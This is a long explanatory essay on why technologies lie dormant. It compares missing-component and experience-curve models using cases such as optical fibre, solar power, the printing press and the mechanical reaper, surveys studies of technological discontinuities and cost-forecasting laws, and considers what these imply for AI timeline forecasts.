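# Missing components and falling costs: two models of why technologies lie dormant, and what they imply for AI timelines

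## Two reasons an invention can lie unused

A technology is dormant when people understand it in principle, or have built a prototype of it, but hardly use it. Dormancy can last a few years or most of a century, and there are two common explanations for it. In the missing-component model, the invention lacks some part, material or method, and dormancy ends when a discrete discovery supplies it. In the experience-curve model, the invention already works but costs too much or performs too poorly, and dormancy ends when steady improvement makes it worth using.

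The two models matter to arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because they have different implications for forecasting. AI forecasters try to estimate when machines will be able to do most of the intellectual work that people now do. They can study the trend in how much computing developers can afford if that is the obstacle, but the trend may be of little help if the obstacle is an idea that nobody has had yet. Each model is easier to examine in older technologies, whose histories are more or less complete.

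### Dating an invention

The length of a dormancy depends on which two dates it is measured between. There are at least four candidates: the dates of the idea, the first prototype, the first useful product, and wide use. Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (2018), traced 13 successful technologies through the last three. They count from the first laboratory test of a prototype. They define market introduction as the first commercial sale or, for power stations, the first commercial unit to supply the grid. Wide use begins in the year the number in service first reaches 20% of its peak, or 20% of the current number if the market is still growing. The median time from prototype to wide use was 32 years.

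| Technology and market | Prototype | First product on the market | Wide use | Years from prototype to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, United States | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |
| Grid-connected solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, United Kingdom | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
| Video cassette recorder, United Kingdom | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Liquid-crystal television, worldwide | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |

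These intervals, from Gross and colleagues, are only a rough guide to dormancy. Some begin too late, as with the solar cell. Experimenters established the photovoltaic effect, its physical basis, in selenium in the late 1870s, some 75 years before Bell Laboratories made its silicon cell. Intervals can also end too late. The American car was not dormant in 1930, but its end date is 1954 because the number of cars kept rising until at least 2014, which raised the 20% mark. The sample also contains only technologies that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many inventions stay dormant for good.

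### A missing component

An enabling component is a part, material or method without which a technology cannot do its job at any realistic budget. A technology that lacks one is impossible for now rather than merely expensive. For example, engineers knew by the mid-1960s how to send telephone signals down an optical fibre, but they had no glass clear enough to carry the light any useful distance.

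The figures in this paragraph come from Charles Kao's Nobel lecture, *Sand from centuries past* (Kao, 2009). The most transparent glass of the time lost 200 decibels (dB) of light per kilometre. Every 10 dB cuts the light to a tenth, so a signal would fall to 1% of its strength within 100 metres and to almost nothing within a kilometre. In a 1966 paper, Kao and George Hockham, who worked at a British telecommunications laboratory, argued that most of this loss came from impurities, chiefly iron, and that the glass itself might scatter as little as 1 dB/km. They set a target of about 20 dB/km, at which 1% of the light survives a kilometre. Glassmakers had never looked into the matter because ordinary glass was clear enough for windows. In 1970 Corning, an American glass company, produced a fibre with a loss of 17 dB/km, and the first commercial generation of fibre systems followed in 1976.

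Telephone companies wanted more capacity and were spending huge sums on a rival scheme that sent very short radio waves down metal pipes, so lack of demand was not the obstacle. Bell Laboratories stopped its own research on that scheme in 1975. Fibre's wait was short, though, with only ten years between the 1966 paper and the first system.

### A falling cost and a threshold

On an experience curve, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total ever produced, doubles. Solar panels are the standard example of the second model. They worked from the 1950s, but their price had to fall for decades before they could compete with other sources of electricity. Max Roser (2023), in Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, puts the fall at about 20% for each doubling of installed capacity, which took the price from $106 a watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. He attributes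 the fall to many small improvements, including larger factories, more efficient panels and cheaper silicon processing.

The experience-curve model needs a second element to explain why a technology lies unused, because a steady fall in price, such as a fifth with every doubling, might otherwise produce an equally steady rise in use. That element is the viability threshold, the level of cost or performance at which a technology becomes worth using for a given purpose. Buyers choose something else while the price is above the threshold and have a reason to switch once it drops below, so a gradual fall in price can produce a fairly sudden rise in use.

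The threshold for selling power to the grid depends on what rival power stations cost. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, the International Renewable Energy Agency's annual survey (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), found that over 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 undercut the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Solar power averaged $44 per megawatt-hour. Gas-fired power became more expensive that year, which made the threshold easier for solar to meet.

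The threshold is different for other purposes. Solar cells went into orbit in 1958 on the American satellite Vanguard 1. IEEE Spectrum's *Photovoltaics in Satellites* puts their cost at the time at about $300 a watt, but satellite builders could ignore the price because they had few other ways to get electricity in space. Oil companies were also early buyers because they needed power on offshore rigs and at other remote sites, according to University College Cork's *Why has the cost of renewable energy fallen so much*. Solar cells therefore became useful at different times for different purposes, and Gross and colleagues' date of 1991 for the first solar product applies to only one market.

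Early buyers of this kind also add to cumulative output, which on this model lowers the price for the next group of buyers. Without them, a working technology could stay unsold at the top of its cost curve indefinitely. Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago* uses the same reasoning to claim that governments could have made solar power cheap earlier by scaling up production sooner. That inference is fair if production caused the fall in price, but weak if the price fell mainly for other reasons and production followed.

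### Where the models overlap

Fibre also had a threshold, Kao's 20 dB/km, and it too varied with the purpose. IEEE Spectrum's *Optical Fiber Pioneer Shares Physics Nobel* notes that early, lossy fibres were already useful for endoscopy, where light needs to travel only a short way into the body. Both models therefore allow for a threshold, but they differ in how a technology reaches it. Before 1966 the loss of glass was not falling steadily, so nobody could have extended a trend to predict when it would be low enough. Loss then dropped from 200 to 17 dB/km within about four years of Kao and Hockham's diagnosis. That discovery began what later looked like a trend, with loss falling to 4 dB/km in 1972 and 0.2 by 1979, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Charles Kao Beat Bell Labs to the Fiber-Optic Revolution* reports.

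John Wentworth makes nearly the same distinction in an online essay, *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, between inventions held back by prices and those held back by a lack of insight. His main example of the first kind is the printing press. Chinese printers had movable type by about 1050. European books, however, were written on parchment, and a 150-page volume took the skins of 12 sheep, which cost far more than the copying. Mechanising the copying would therefore have saved little. That changed with cheap paper from the fourteenth century, and Gutenberg's press came about a century later.

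Readers of the essay raised two serious objections. One pointed out that Gutenberg himself contributed a hand mould for casting letters in lead, which made type cheap and durable for the first time. On that account, the press had been missing a component after all. Another replied that price changes usually come from other inventions, so the ultimate limit is always insight. In this reader's example, Europeans lacked cheap paper because the knowledge of how to make it took centuries to arrive from China.

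The second objection seems historically correct, but the distinction still holds. Roser's list of what made solar panels cheap is also a list of insights, but they were small and numerous, and the price could have kept falling without any single one of them. A forecaster can extrapolate the sum of many small advances, but not one large advance. The printing press probably needed both cheap paper and cheap type, and many other cases will turn out to be similar mixtures.

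### Causes that neither model covers

Legal restrictions can also keep a technology out of use, so a forecast based only on cost and engineering can be badly wrong. Wentworth leaves this out when he says that every unused technology was either unprofitable until prices shifted, or profitable but beyond anyone's ability to build. The combined-cycle gas turbine, a power station that runs a second turbine on the waste heat of the first, was on sale in Japan and France by 1970. It entered the UK market only in 1990, and Gross and colleagues attribute part of the delay to a European legal restriction on burning gas for electricity between 1975 and 1990. The turbine then took five years to reach wide use in the UK, helped by the liberalisation of the British electricity market.

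Missing infrastructure is another cause. In Gross and colleagues' sample, consumer products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years to go from prototype to wide use, while those that had to create a new market took 35.5. The researchers suggest that new products are delayed by a lack of supporting networks and institutions, which replacements inherit. The sample includes only nine consumer products, so this is weak evidence. Weak demand can also hold a technology back. Most Americans couldn't buy a car, for example, until household incomes rose. Rising incomes bring a technology closer to viability even if the technology itself doesn't improve, and the experience-curve model doesn't predict when that will happen.

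Some delays have no obvious economic explanation. STIAS's *Sleeping Beauties* (2021), an account of a lecture by the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study, mentions the Olmecs of ancient Mexico, whose figurines show that they knew of the wheel, although they did not use it for transport. The cardiac pacemaker originated in the late nineteenth century but was dismissed as a gadget and lay dormant until the 1950s. Wagner attributes such delays to an invention's surroundings, including social, political and cultural factors, and holds that nobody can predict when a dormant invention will come into use.

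### What a forecaster can do with each model

Wagner's verdict is too strong for technologies whose costs follow a reliable curve, but Our World in Data warns that most do not. Bicycles, refrigerators and coal power stations, for example, have not become exponentially cheaper with output. A forecaster has to decide whether a technology is waiting for lower costs or for a discovery, because she can extrapolate a cost trend to a date but can only estimate the chance of a discovery each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device costs four times what buyers will pay and that its cost falls by 10% a year. Buyers will be able to afford it in about 13 years. Now suppose instead that the device lacks a component, which researchers have a 5% chance of finding in any given year. They have a 49% chance of finding it within 13 years, so the midpoints of the two forecasts are almost the same.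 But if ten years pass with no device, the forecaster using the cost trend expects it in about three more, while the one waiting for a discovery still faces about even odds of waiting more than another 13. At the outset, there was also about one chance in twenty that the search would last more than 58 years. Both calculations are simplified, since in practice the rate at which costs fall can change and researchers can make progress towards a discovery.

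Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the network, which means a computer repeatedly runs it on examples, measures its errors and changes the numbers slightly to reduce them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Forecasters like training compute because they can count it, price it and plot it against time.

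Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. One could come without the other, at least for a while, since laws or high running costs might keep a very capable system out of most workplaces. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date on which AGI or transformative AI arrives. A forecaster might give a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one, and these probabilities depend a good deal on exactly how they define the term.

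On the experience-curve model, the viability threshold for AGI is the amount of training compute that would be enough to build it with methods much like today's. The forecaster estimates that amount and projects when developers will be able to afford it. The estimate of the threshold is the weak point, because nobody can look up the compute AGI requires the way a solar company in 1990 could look up the price of electricity from coal.

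On the missing-component model, no affordable amount of compute would be enough without some further method, just as the glass available in 1965 could not have carried a telephone call across a country at any price. Kao and Hockham could name what was wrong with the glass, state how pure it had to be, and show that physics allowed it. Without a similar specification, a claim that AI lacks a component is much harder to assess.

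## The missing-component model

Applying the missing-component model to a dormant technology means making three claims. First, the technology needs a particular part, material or method that has no substitute. Second, no realistic budget could have bought that component before it was discovered. Third, historians can identify the event that produced it, even if they disagree about the exact year. All three claims are true of optical fibre. Sending light across a country requires very clear glass, which nobody could buy in 1965 and Corning first made in 1970.

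The budget condition is the hardest to define, because money buys research as well as goods. The atomic bomb helps to show the limits of what a budget can buy. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs, at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The bomb relies on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which physicists had discovered only shortly before. Once they knew about fission, a very large budget could buy a bomb. The same budget would not have bought one a generation earlier, because nobody knew to look for it. More spending on physics might have brought the discovery of fission forward, but no government could have guaranteed it by a given year.

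### Limited by price or limited by insight

John Wentworth's essay *Two Kinds of Technology Change* offers a way to check these conditions against history. In a price-limited case, the idea is old and buyers appear only when prices change. His examples include early telegraphs, submarines and steam engines. In an insight-limited case, the demand comes first. People wanted flight and electric light long before they could have either, and gliders, balloons and arc lamps didn't really solve the problem. The Wright brothers and Edison each developed a way to test many designs quickly, found one that worked, and soon saw others adopt it.

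Wentworth explains both cases with one geometrical picture. Producers move towards the most profitable option until they reach the limits of what technology allows, and they settle at a corner where two limits meet. A small change in prices leaves them there, but a large enough change makes a different corner more profitable, and they move to it all at once. An old invention can therefore come into use without being changed. An insight moves one of the limits, which gives producers already at that limit a reason to adopt the new method straight away.

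Three tests follow from this. The first is whether more money would have ended the wait. If a rich enough buyer could have had a working version, the technology was expensive rather than impossible. The second is whether many people had tried and failed despite existing demand, which suggests that something was missing. The third is whether adoption followed quickly once the supposed component appeared. If adoption took decades more, some other obstacle probably remained.

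None of these tests is decisive. Optical fibre does poorly on the test of failed attempts because glassmakers had never tried to make such clear glass, and a component can stay missing because nobody is looking for it. Quick adoption is also weak evidence, because a price-limited technology can spread quickly once its price falls below the viability threshold. The money test is closest to the definition, but to apply it historians have to estimate what a budget that nobody offered would have achieved.

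### Movable type

Wentworth credits the European printing press to cheap paper, while one of his readers credits it to Gutenberg's method of casting type in lead. According to this reader, earlier printers made their letters from wood, bronze or ceramic. Such type was expensive and wore out quickly, so it was uneconomical for large print runs. Gutenberg's method remained the best available until well into the twentieth century.

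The result of the money test depends on what the press was for. A wealthy patron in 1400 could presumably have paid a craftsman to carve a set of type, so printing was possible. But a commercial press had to make books more cheaply than copyists did, and no amount of spending would have made carved type cheap. If the reader is right about the costs, cast type was an enabling component for commercial printing but only an improvement for prestige printing.

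There is little evidence of failed attempts. Wentworth supposes that some tired monk must have had the idea earlier, but he names no European who tried it and gave up. China had movable type, but it did not catch on there. One comment attributes this to the enormous number of Chinese characters and another to the high cost of capital relative to labour, but neither explanation involves a missing component.

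The timing gives some support to each side. The press came about a century after cheap paper, a long delay if paper was the only obstacle. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden jumps in technological trends by a group that researches the future of AI, found that book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. Grace reports that the real price of books also seems to have dropped sharply after the press, but that a similarly large drop had come not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. She doesn't trust the price data enough to conclude much, but taken at face value, the two drops are what one would expect if commercial printing needed both a cheaper material and a better method.

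### Babbage's engines

The dispute over Charles Babbage's computing machines is harder to settle. Wentworth says that Babbage and Ada Lovelace had all the key ideas for the modern computer in the 1820s, but that nobody wanted to pay for one until the American census of 1890, which would make the computer price-limited for about seventy years. A reader replies that the obstacle was machining. The analytical engine, the more ambitious of Babbage's designs, needed thousands of very small, precise gears, which the reader claims nobody could make until well into the twentieth century.

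The census is poor evidence for Wentworth's version. As a comment on the essay points out, the 1890 machines sorted records and counted how many had a given field marked, but could not do arithmetic or logic, and their makers were not trying to build a general-purpose machine. So there were paying customers for data processing in 1890, but they were not buying a cheaper version of Babbage's invention.

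The result of the money test depends on whether the workshops of Babbage's time could make even one accurate gear by slow and careful work. If they could, making thousands was a question of expense; if not, precision machining was a missing component. The claim that they couldn't make one comes from a second-hand report of a friend's university project, so it deserves little weight. The other tests don't help, because Wentworth names no rivals who tried and failed to build a similar engine, and nobody can say how quickly users would have adopted a machine that Babbage never finished.

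One reader says that Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, which pumped water out of mines, depended on brass-working techniques that did not exist before 1700. Wentworth answers that if there had been demand earlier, somebody would have found a design that worked with cruder parts, and that Newcomen used what was available. Another reader doubts that demand was lacking, since flooded mines were an old problem and manufacturers later built hundreds of the engines. Whoever is right about demand, Wentworth's answer applies to any claim that a component was missing, because other possible designs might not have needed it.

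### Does every price fall rest on a discovery?

One objection is that price changes come from other inventions. If this objection succeeded, every price-limited case would become an insight-limited one. Paper is a good example, because Europeans already knew how to make it when another invention, the water-powered mill, made it much cheaper and better.

The two models, however, describe the last obstacle facing a particular technology, not the origin of everything it uses. A would-be printer in 1350 could do little about papermaking, but he could watch the price of paper and estimate roughly when printing would be profitable. If he lacked a way to make durable type, he had no comparable trend to watch. The models therefore differ in whether people at the time could have measured the obstacle and projected when it would be overcome, even if every price can ultimately be traced to some insight.

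The objection is stronger when a price fell because of one or two large discoveries. In *Added techprior database*, a set of judgements on the history of old technologies, Nuño Sempere (2020) attributes a large fall in the price of aluminium to two chemical processes, Bayer and Hall–Héroult. According to his notes on glass, bottles cost $1.80 per gross (144 bottles) to make by hand, but 10 to 12 cents per gross on an automatic machine that came into use in 1905. If a product had been waiting for cheap aluminium or cheap bottles, a forecaster who extrapolated the earlier price would have been badly wrong, because the product depended on a discovery in another industry. When a price depends on only one or two advances, its fall is as hard to predict as the arrival of a missing component.

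### Threshold crossings that look like breakthroughs

In 1919 two British airmen, Alcock and Brown, made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in a modified bomber that took about 16 hours. Their average speed was around four times the record for passenger liners. AI Impacts calculates that this put the record for crossing the ocean 351 years ahead of its previous trend. Someone who saw only that record would probably conclude that engineers had made a remarkable discovery in 1919.

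Grace has a more ordinary explanation. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew just hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes improved in both speed and range over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until planes could fly far enough to cross, when all those gains counted at once.

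The size of such a jump depends on the old technology as well as the new one. If the record has been growing by a fraction *h* each year, a new technology that is *k* times as fast arrives ln *k* / ln(1 + *h*) years ahead of the trend. A plane four times as fast as the record would be about 139 years ahead if ships had been gaining 1% a year, and about 28 years ahead if they had been gaining 5%.

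Intercontinental missiles also broke a record by crossing a threshold. The Russian R-7, first tested successfully in August 1957, travelled at around 11,000 miles per hour. It cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, a jump that AI Impacts estimates as roughly 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the maximum range is *v*²/*g*, where *v* is that speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 1,600 miles requires about 5 kilometres per second, which gives an average speed over the ground of about 7,000 knots. The fastest transatlantic aircraft in AI Impacts' data, from 1945, flew at 288 knots. Any missile that could cross the Atlantic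 would therefore break the record by a very large margin, however gradually rockets had improved. Grace argues that someone who had followed the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

The Wright brothers may well have found a component that flight had lacked, as Wentworth thinks. But the jump in the Atlantic record came 16 years later, so we can't use it to determine whether a component was missing or when they found it.

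### The mechanical reaper

Sales figures can mislead in the same way as speed records. Obed Hussey sold his first reaper, a machine for harvesting grain, in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick demonstrated his own soon afterwards. Yet *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Olmstead, 1975) notes that nearly twenty years passed before farmers began to give up their scythes in large numbers. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, historians traditionally attributed the surge in adoption in the mid-1850s to the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. In the 1960s the economist Paul David offered another explanation, that most farms had been too small.

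A farmer pays the same for a reaper whether he harvests five acres with it or fifty, but the wages he saves grow with the acreage. Let *C* be the yearly cost of owning the machine, *L* the days of labour it saves per acre, and *w* the daily wage. In the simplest version of the model, the reaper pays for itself on any farm with more than *C*/(*Lw*) acres of grain. This threshold falls if reapers get cheaper or wages rise, and in the Midwest wages were rising relative to the price of reapers. Farms were also getting larger as grain production moved west.

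*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an unsigned paper on McCormick's early sales, summarises David's figures. At the beginning of the 1850s, a farmer needed about 46 acres of wheat for a reaper to pay for itself. This threshold was 21 acres above the average wheat acreage in 1849–53, but only 5 acres above it in the next four years.

The average farm was still too small, so the explanation depends on how much farm sizes varied. Suppose they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 acres (an invented figure). The share of farms above the threshold would have risen from about 8% when the average farm was 21 acres below it to about 37% when the gap was 5 acres. The number of farms on which a reaper paid would have more than quadrupled within a few years, without any discovery or improvement in the reaper.

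Olmstead disputed several of David's assumptions. In a random sample from McCormick's ledgers, farmers had jointly bought 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859. Other farmers hired reapers. A small farm was therefore less of an obstacle than David supposed. Farmers who had a reaper may also have planted more wheat because of it, in which case large acreages were partly a result of adoption. The machine had also improved considerably since the 1830s. Jones (1977), in a *Comment* on Olmstead's article, replied that Olmstead had exaggerated how much his corrections raised the threshold.

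*The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70* (Pomfret 1974) tested the idea more thoroughly in Ontario, where reapers spread about a decade later than in the United States. David had compared the threshold with the average farm, but Pomfret used the whole distribution of farm sizes, so he could predict the number of reapers. His estimates followed the actual path of adoption. Contrary to David, he found that the prices of labour and machines mattered less than the growth in farm size, and that improvements in design mattered most. The self-raking reaper, for example, needed one operator instead of two. Pomfret also found that changes in wages or farm size made hardly any difference to adoption until they reached a critical region, where they began to have a large effect.

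Joint purchases and better designs complicate David's account, but they don't make the reaper a case of a missing component. A farmer with enough money could have bought a working machine in the 1830s. Someone who didn't know the reaper was that old might mistake the surge in adoption twenty years later for the result of a new invention.

### How often trends jump

AI Impacts studied such jumps systematically to learn whether AI was likely to have one. It looked for discontinuities, which it defined as single advances that put a measure many years ahead of its extrapolated trend. The researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances, found historical data on related measures, and projected each trend forward as a straight line or an exponential curve. In their example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year stands at 600, and five years later a new development takes it to 800.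 That is 100 years of progress in five years, which makes it a discontinuity of 95 years. They call a discontinuity large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the new point is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

Grace, who wrote up the results, gives the number of trends as 37 in her introduction and 38 in her summary. The correct number is almost certainly 38, because AI Impacts' full write-up uses it throughout and it matches her figure of 53% for the 20 trends with some discontinuity (20 of 37 would be 54%). Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. Ten events produced all of these discontinuities, and Grace's comments on them suggest a wide range of causes.

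| Event | What jumped | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Unclear, but four taller pyramids followed within about a century |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | The ambition of its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel; the ship ran at a loss |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | An existing land technology reached across an ocean |
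| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | New funding, after the first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | The German army accepted poor accuracy in order to frighten Paris |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | The range of planes passed a threshold |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | A new theory of bridge design, and an unusually valuable crossing |
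| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | The discovery of fission, and very high spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | The range of rockets passed a threshold |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | The discovery of a new class of materials |

Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor clearly depended on a new discovery, though the bridge may have too. Most of the other jumps came from thresholds, money or a determination to build something very large.

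The inference also fails in the other direction, because important discoveries can barely affect a trend. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, work only at low temperatures, and physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The material was surprising and won its discoverers a Nobel Prize, but it put the temperature record only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend. The large jump came a year later, when a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin.

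Optical fibre is an even better example. AI Impacts measured telecommunications performance from 1840 to 2015 by multiplying the amount of data a link could carry by the distance. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years in this measure or in the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018, when the cables changed from copper to fibre. Presumably the first fibres were only somewhat better than the alternatives and then improved. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

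AI Impacts chose its trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so its 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. The results also depend on which curve the researchers projected. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards the vertical and fits the earlier ships well. The results depend, too, on what the researchers measured. Features of individual products, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. This may be because a single extravagant project can set a record for size, whereas changing the output of an industry or the death rate from a disease takes much more.

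Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a list that Wikipedia's editors had compiled for their own purposes. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity in their progress, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, or 24% of the list. This sample is much less biased towards discontinuities, but the judgements are rougher, and Sempere suspected that his own interest in discontinuities made him too ready to see them. He guessed that about a third of his big ones would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust discontinuities, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

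The overlap between the two surveys suggests this discount is reasonable. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies on Sempere's list. Sempere thought big discontinuities were plausible in seven of them, but AI Impacts had found them in only three. Eight cases are too few to establish the rate, however. An AI Impacts researcher also objected that a broad field such as robotics has more chances to contain a discontinuity than a narrow one such as condoms. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories.

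Sempere, like Grace, counts technologies as discontinuities for several different reasons. He includes the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, because the method itself was revolutionary. He includes radar because governments developed it extremely fast during the Second World War, and the car because of Ford's production methods.

Some critics consider the exercise misguided. They argue that, with enough hindsight, an investigator can find a measure on which almost any breakthrough looks gradual. AI Impacts found, for example, that nuclear weapons were not clearly more cost-effective than conventional explosives, but cost-effectiveness was hardly what mattered about them in 1945. These critics would rather ask whether an advance came too fast for the people it affected to respond. That question is more useful to anyone preparing for a new technology, but it is still about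 speed, and a cost that falls below a threshold can catch people unprepared just as a discovery can.

A forecaster who thinks that a technology lacks a component needs to know how often people who look for a missing component find it, and how long they take. The 32% and 24% figures don't measure either. A count of jumps includes planes and missiles that had merely passed a threshold, and it leaves out optical fibre. Both surveys also consist almost entirely of technologies that eventually worked, so they contain very few failed searches. Sempere's list includes one, the perpetual motion machine, which inventors have been trying to build since the Middle Ages.

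## The experience-curve model

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, published a study of what aeroplanes cost to build, in which he proposed the experience curve. Researchers have since reported the same pattern for many other products, and they also call it Wright's law. If *C*(1) is the cost of the first unit, the cost of unit number *x* is

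*C*(*x*) = *C*(1) · *x*^(−*b*)

where *b* measures how fast the cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*).

A typical learning rate is 20%, according to McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, which makes *b* about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the thousandth about $108. Later savings come much more slowly, because each further 20% cut requires as many new units as everyone has made so far. At a 20% learning rate, cumulative output must grow about 1,300-fold for costs to fall tenfold. At 10%, it must grow nearly 4-million-fold, so a modest error in the learning rate can make a long-range forecast badly wrong.

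### Output or time

In the generalised Moore's law, cost depends only on the date, and not on how much people have made, as it does in Wright's law. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Applied to costs in general, his rule becomes *C*(*t*) = *C*(0) · e^(−*at*), where *t* is the time in years and *a* is the annual rate of decline.

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative output also grows exponentially, at a rate *g*, so that *x*(*t*) = *x*(0) · e^(*gt*). Solving this for *t* and substituting the result into Moore's formula gives

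*C* = *C*(0) · (*x*/*x*(0))^(−*a*/*g*)

This is Wright's law with *b* = *a*/*g*. If cost falls at 8% a year and cumulative output grows at 25%, *b* is 0.32 and the learning rate is 20%. A chart of cost against cumulative output would show a perfect experience curve even if making more units had no effect on cost.

Data on real technologies largely fit Sahal's argument. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on 62 technologies and found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. Their direct measurements of *b* agreed closely with *a*/*g*.

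A learning rate may therefore be no more than the ratio of two trends, and this can produce odd results. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated *b* for 51 products. American milk production improved by about 2% a year while its cumulative output grew by only 0.7%, so *b* is 2.6 and the implied learning rate is 83%. At 0.7% a year, however, cumulative output takes about a century to double. Danish wind turbines became cheaper nearly twice as fast as milk, but their learning rate is only 5% because their cumulative output grew at 36% a year. Milk's odd result is partly due to a correction the researchers made for output before their records began, but it still seems implausible that dairy farmers learn from experience so much better than turbine makers.

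The laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of output changes. If production suddenly starts growing faster, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of such a change to tell which law was right.

### Testing the laws on past data

Researchers can check how well each law would have forecast costs without knowing why costs fall. The usual method is hindcasting, in which they fit the law to the data available at a past date, forecast later costs, and compare the forecasts with the actual costs. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any record and still forecast badly.

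Nagy and colleagues ran this test on six proposed laws, using annual records 10 to 39 years long. The first three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. The fourth, proposed by Goddard, makes cost depend on each year's output rather than the running total, which attributes falling costs entirely to economies of scale. The fifth combined Wright's law with Goddard's, and the sixth combined Wright's with Moore's.

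The law combining Wright's and Moore's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. The other five laws performed similarly. Wright's did best, Moore's was slightly worse at long horizons, and Goddard's was worse at short ones. Forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

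A good forecast also needs an honest margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and *n* is a random shock. The model is a random walk, so every shock is permanent. If a shortage raises the cost by 10% this year, the forecaster starts next year from the higher cost and doesn't expect it to return to the old trend line. Earlier studies had usually assumed that costs scatter around a fixed line, so that a bad year doesn't affect later costs.

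To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and extended the average change over the previous *m* years. Let *K*² be the variance of the yearly shocks. The expected squared error is then approximately

*K*² · (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate however well the forecaster knows the trend. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend, an error that compounds each year. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that the error from misjudging the trend is larger. Very short records also need a correction factor, (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate *K* as well.

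Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. To get as many forecasts as possible, they based each one on only six years of data, which yielded 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks are correlated, so a year in which cost falls unusually fast tends to precede another. Once they allowed for this, with a single correlation parameter for all the technologies, the formula matched the size and spread of the errors well. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress had been slower than forecast.

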